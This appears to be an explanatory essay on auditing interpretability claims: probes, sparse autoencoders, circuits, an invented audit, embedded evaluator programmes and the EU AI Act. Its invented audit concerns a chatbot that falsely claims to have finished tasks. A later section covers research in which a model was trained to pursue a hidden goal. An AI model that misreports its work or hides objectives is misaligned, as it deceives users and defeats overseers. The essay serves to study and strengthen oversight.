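| Classifying inputs | Which groups a linear boundary can separate | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Steering | The subspace that holds the concept | Mixing coordinates within that subspace |
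| Editing knowledge | Each individual feature | Reordering and rescaling |

Suppose a network has one feature for speech, $s$, and one for music, $m$, and an analyst recovers only $a = s + m$ and $b = s - m$. She can still detect speech, because $s = (a + b)/2$ and a linear probe can learn that formula. But if she mistakes $a$ for the speech feature and raises it by 1 while keeping $b$ fixed, she raises speech and music by 0.5 each. To edit speech alone, she needs to know how the two features are mixed.

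Joshi and colleagues leave open which requirements are enough in practice. For language models, an analyst can't list the whole equivalence class. She can compare ten dictionaries and report what they share, but an eleventh might lack it unless she has a proof that covers the rest of the class.

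## What an audit can conclude from each method

An auditor who wants to compare ten dictionaries has to pay for ten training runs, and whether she needs them depends on the statement she has to sign. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a proposal from an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, would have outside evaluators verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make. For a claim about a network's internals, that can mean answering three different questions:

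| Question | Property it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody else reproduce the reported result? | Determinism, or agreement within sampling error | Rerun the explainer with the same files, settings and seed |
| Is the stated finding the only one the evidence allows? | Identifiability, up to a named equivalence class | Look for a rival that passes the same tests (only a proof can exclude all rivals) |
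| Will it hold for other inputs or the next version? | Stability under that particular change | Repeat the analysis on those inputs or that version |

A company can pass the reproduction test even if it has lost its random seed. Suppose it reports a Shapley value of 0.46 for the word "not" and the auditor's rerun gives 0.55, each with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so the gap of 0.09 could easily be sampling error.

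### Claims to sign and claims to strike out

Many unsupported claims about a network's internals have a weaker version that the same evidence does support. These examples are invented:

| Method | The auditor can sign | She should strike out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | "Near this image, the score for 'dog' minus 'cat' is most sensitive to these regions" | "The network recognised the dog by its ears" |
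| Probe | "A linear probe detects refusal at this layer with 94 per cent accuracy on new prompts of this kind" | "This is the model's refusal direction" |
| SAE | "This dictionary has a latent for legal citations, and eight of ten other seeds gave a similar one" | "The model has exactly these features" |
| Circuit | "With all other edges set to their values on corrupted prompts, these edges give the right name on 95 per cent of prompts" | "This is the mechanism for the task" |

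For a saliency map, the auditor should ask which score the program differentiated and, if the method uses a baseline, what image the baseline is. She should then recompute the map with other plausible baselines and on nearby inputs. If a doctor will act on the map, those inputs should include a second scan of the same patient, because stability under invisible pixel noise is weak evidence of stability between scans. She should compare regions rather than individual pixels, since the highest-ranked pixels can change while the bright area stays in place.

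An auditor can test the network directly. Suppose a gradient map marks a shadow in the upper left of a scan as decisive. Replacing that area with tissue from healthy scans lowers the predicted probability of disease only from 0.91 to 0.88, while replacing an unmarked area lowers it to 0.40. The map may still be an exact gradient, but it poorly indicates which area the prediction depends on. The auditor should request a new map for the next version of the network, since a plain gradient takes little compute.

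For a probe, the auditor should start with accuracy on prompts that were not used to train it. If the probe is right on 470 of 500 new prompts, its true accuracy on such prompts is probably between 92 and 96 per cent. She should also demand separate figures for data that differ from the training set, such as translated requests, new jailbreaks and harmless questions with alarming words. If a tenth of the prompts are translated, a probe that is 67 per cent accurate on those and 97 per cent accurate on the rest still averages 94 per cent.

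These figures don't show what the direction means. If a second probe, trained with another optimiser or penalty, is equally accurate but points elsewhere, the company has to stop calling its direction "the refusal direction". Lee and Kondor add that a checkpoint's coordinates aren't part of the information it represents, even when the analysis covers only that checkpoint. A company that rotates its model before release therefore has to convert the monitor to the new coordinates.

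### Finding a feature and ruling one out

A company needs only one good example to show that an SAE has a latent for some concept, but it can't show that the network has no such feature without evidence that its search would have found one if it existed.

Barez and colleagues recommend three tests for a positive finding. Removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's answers, activating it alone should produce the concept, and its effects should match that concept and no others. They also recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition. If individual latents don't reappear with a new seed but the subspace they span does, the auditor can sign a statement about the subspace.

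A negative finding can be wrong because the feature might lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The dictionary may also have fewer working latents than its size suggests, because 10 to 50 per cent of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead.

Barez and colleagues describe a less obvious cause, called absorption. A latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. An auditor who monitors only the general latent will miss the word. To detect this, the auditor can train a probe for the same concept and look for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the latent doesn't. If another active latent points along the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause. The auditor should run this test on any latent that a company uses to trigger alerts.

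### Checks for a circuit

Méloux and colleagues separate two sources of instability in circuits: variance from using a limited sample of prompts, and sensitivity to the analyst's choices. An auditor needs to test both. She can measure the variance by following their procedure of redrawing the prompts 100 times and running the whole discovery program on each set. To test sensitivity to the analyst's choices, she should change how the program combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for the original activations. An edge's score depends on the substitute as well as the prompt, so she needs to try several substitutes, such as activations from prompts with swapped or unrelated names, and average activations. A useful report states how often each edge appeared under each condition.

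Checking the edges in a filing takes far less computation than searching for others. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the network per edge and prompt for exact scores. With 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, but only 40,000 for a filing of two hundred edges. An auditor can therefore verify every filed edge exactly, without relying on the gradient approximation that found it.

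An auditor can look for rival circuits by excluding the edges of the circuit the company filed and running the discovery program again. This finds only circuits that share no edges with the filed one, so the auditor should also try excluding smaller groups of those edges. If another circuit passes the company's own test, the company can't call its circuit the mechanism. If the search finds none, the program may have missed one.

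People can also shape explanations deliberately, so the auditor should choose the seeds, baselines and test prompts herself.

### An invented audit from start to finish

In this invented example of an audit, a company sells a chatbot for office work and states in its safety report, "No deception feature found". The company trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on one layer of the chatbot. It then collected 200 answers in which the chatbot falsely claimed to have finished a task, and 200 in which it told the truth. The company would count a latent as a deception feature if that latent alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The best latent reached 0.71.

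The auditor receives the checkpoint, the training activations, the code and the seed. Her rerun produces the same dictionary, bit for bit, and the same best score of 0.71. She can confirm that the company ran the search it described and reported the result correctly.

She then trains nine more SAEs, changing only the seed. Three of them contain a latent that meets the criterion, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91. Since she has now searched 163,840 latents, she checks whether luck could explain these scores. With 200 answers in each group, a latent unrelated to honesty would score about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A score of 0.88 is about 13 standard deviations above that, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

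A shortcut is more plausible, because the false answers might be longer or concern different tasks. She therefore writes new pairs of tasks in which the chatbot gives the same answer to both, but the answer is true for only one. The three scores fall by about 0.02, so most of the signal isn't due to length or topic.

Next, she returns to the company's own SAE. Six of its latents have AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.71, and a small probe that combines them reaches 0.89. The three new latents lie mostly within the space spanned by these six, which contains 92 per cent of their squared length. For a random direction in the layer's 4,096-dimensional space, the figure would be about 0.15 per cent. The company's dictionary already contained nearly the same information, but it was spread over several latents, and the search tested only one latent at a time.

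To test whether the chatbot uses this information, she subtracts the component along one of the new latents while the chatbot works on 1,000 tasks. The rate of false claims drops from 12 to 5 per cent. When she subtracts components along random directions of the same length instead, the rate stays between 11 and 13 per cent. The latent's direction therefore affects the rate of false claims, but nearby directions might affect it just as much.

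The auditor replaces "No deception feature found" with three findings: no single latent in the company's SAE met the criterion, three of the nine SAEs trained from other seeds had one that did, and a small subspace of this layer separates false claims of finished work from true ones. She doesn't claim to have found *the* deception feature, because her evidence covers only one kind of lie in one layer, and the chatbot might represent other lies differently.

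If all ten SAEs had found nothing, she still could not have signed the original sentence. Suppose a suitable latent appears in a share $q$ of training runs. The chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

If each SAE training run has a probability $q = 0.3$ of finding the property, one run misses it 70 per cent of the time and ten runs all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. After ten failures, an auditor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that $q$ is below 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 runs, all of them failures. Even then, $q$ could be zero for SAEs of this design although a probe reads the property easily, so a search for something dangerous should always include a probe.

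The auditor turns the probe into an alarm, with a threshold that flags 2 per cent of honest answers. Some months later, the company fine-tunes the chatbot. On the new version, the probe's AUROC is almost the same, but all the scores are higher, so the alarm flags 9 per cent of honest answers. The auditor sets a new threshold on fresh examples before the company relies on the alarm.

### What developers and researchers report

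Developers already publish some evidence from inside their models. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 includes steering experiments on whether the model detected that it was being tested. For a steering vector computed from one pair of prompts, the check comparable to changing the seed is to try other vectors, because subtracting one activation from another involves no random choice. Anthropic's researchers tried several vectors, and the result depended on which one they used.

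In another exercise from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Because the researchers had planted the goal, they could tell when a search had failed, which auditors ordinarily can't. A company that wants to claim a feature is absent could run the same kind of control by training a copy of its model to deceive and checking whether its search detects the deception.

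Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom publish circuits with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If two designs differ by less than two runs of the same design with different random seeds, the difference cannot be attributed to the design. Few published comparisons have rigorously checked this.

### Who can rerun and perturb

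To carry out the hypothetical audit, an outsider would need the checkpoint, the data, the explainer's code, enough computing power for ten training runs and permission to publish the result. Until recently, few outsiders had all of these at a leading AI company. In autumn 2026, two companies announced programmes for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for another organisation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six researchers have internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories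 set in advance, including information about model architectures. A circuit diagram could fall into that category, because it shows layers and attention heads.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not interpretability, but it shows how redaction affects a reader's view of rival explanations. METR could freely share its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that rival interpretations exist but lack most of the evidence needed to choose between them.

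OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and Apollo also gets computing power for its own tests. For METR, OpenAI lists records of the model's behaviour during training and the ability to sample from checkpoints. Text samples are enough to study behaviour, but training an SAE also requires activations.

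Goodfire is the assessor whose stated task is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well produce good interpretability research, but it is not designed as an independent check on OpenAI's published explanations.

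Time and scope also limit which questions an assessor can answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. By early December Apollo was using that right. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't test whether a finding from that part holds for the rest of the training run or for the next model.

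EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from reaching a definitive finding. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, says that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

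Access to employees can matter even when an auditor has the model's files, and it has already changed one finding about SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope shared a seed. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, an assessor who learned something like this from an OpenAI employee could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessor could establish it independently. Configuration files that record every seed would solve this particular problem.

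Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The invented audit supports both points. The exact rerun was repeatable and confirmed a misleading sentence, and it took expertise to see that the seed needed to change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

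Few companies will host embedded evaluators, so for most AI systems the law will determine what an auditor can demand. Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The provider's instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps the deployer explain and interpret the output.

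Article 86 gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a deployer's decision if it was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right doesn't extend to systems for critical infrastructure.

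Neither article requires an explanation to be repeatable or unique. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be consistent in their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover explanations of those systems. A provider could therefore file a circuit that changes with every new sample of prompts without breaking an explicit rule in these articles. A regulator might still argue that such a circuit doesn't help anyone interpret the output.

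The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's proposal didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 86. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the proposal did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much practical effect the right it grants will have before December 2027.

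The Act also does not specify when a retrained model still counts as the audited system. Glukhov wants version registries to record whether each new model is an update or a replacement. An auditor could use that record to decide which findings to retest.

In an explanation under Article 86, a bank can avoid most of the uniqueness problem by describing what the system would have done with different inputs. "With two fewer late payments and everything else unchanged, version 3.1 would have recommended approval" describes one system's output. If that version gives the same output for the same input, anyone who can run it can check the statement, and there is only one right answer. The statement must include the version number because an equally accurate successor might still recommend refusal.
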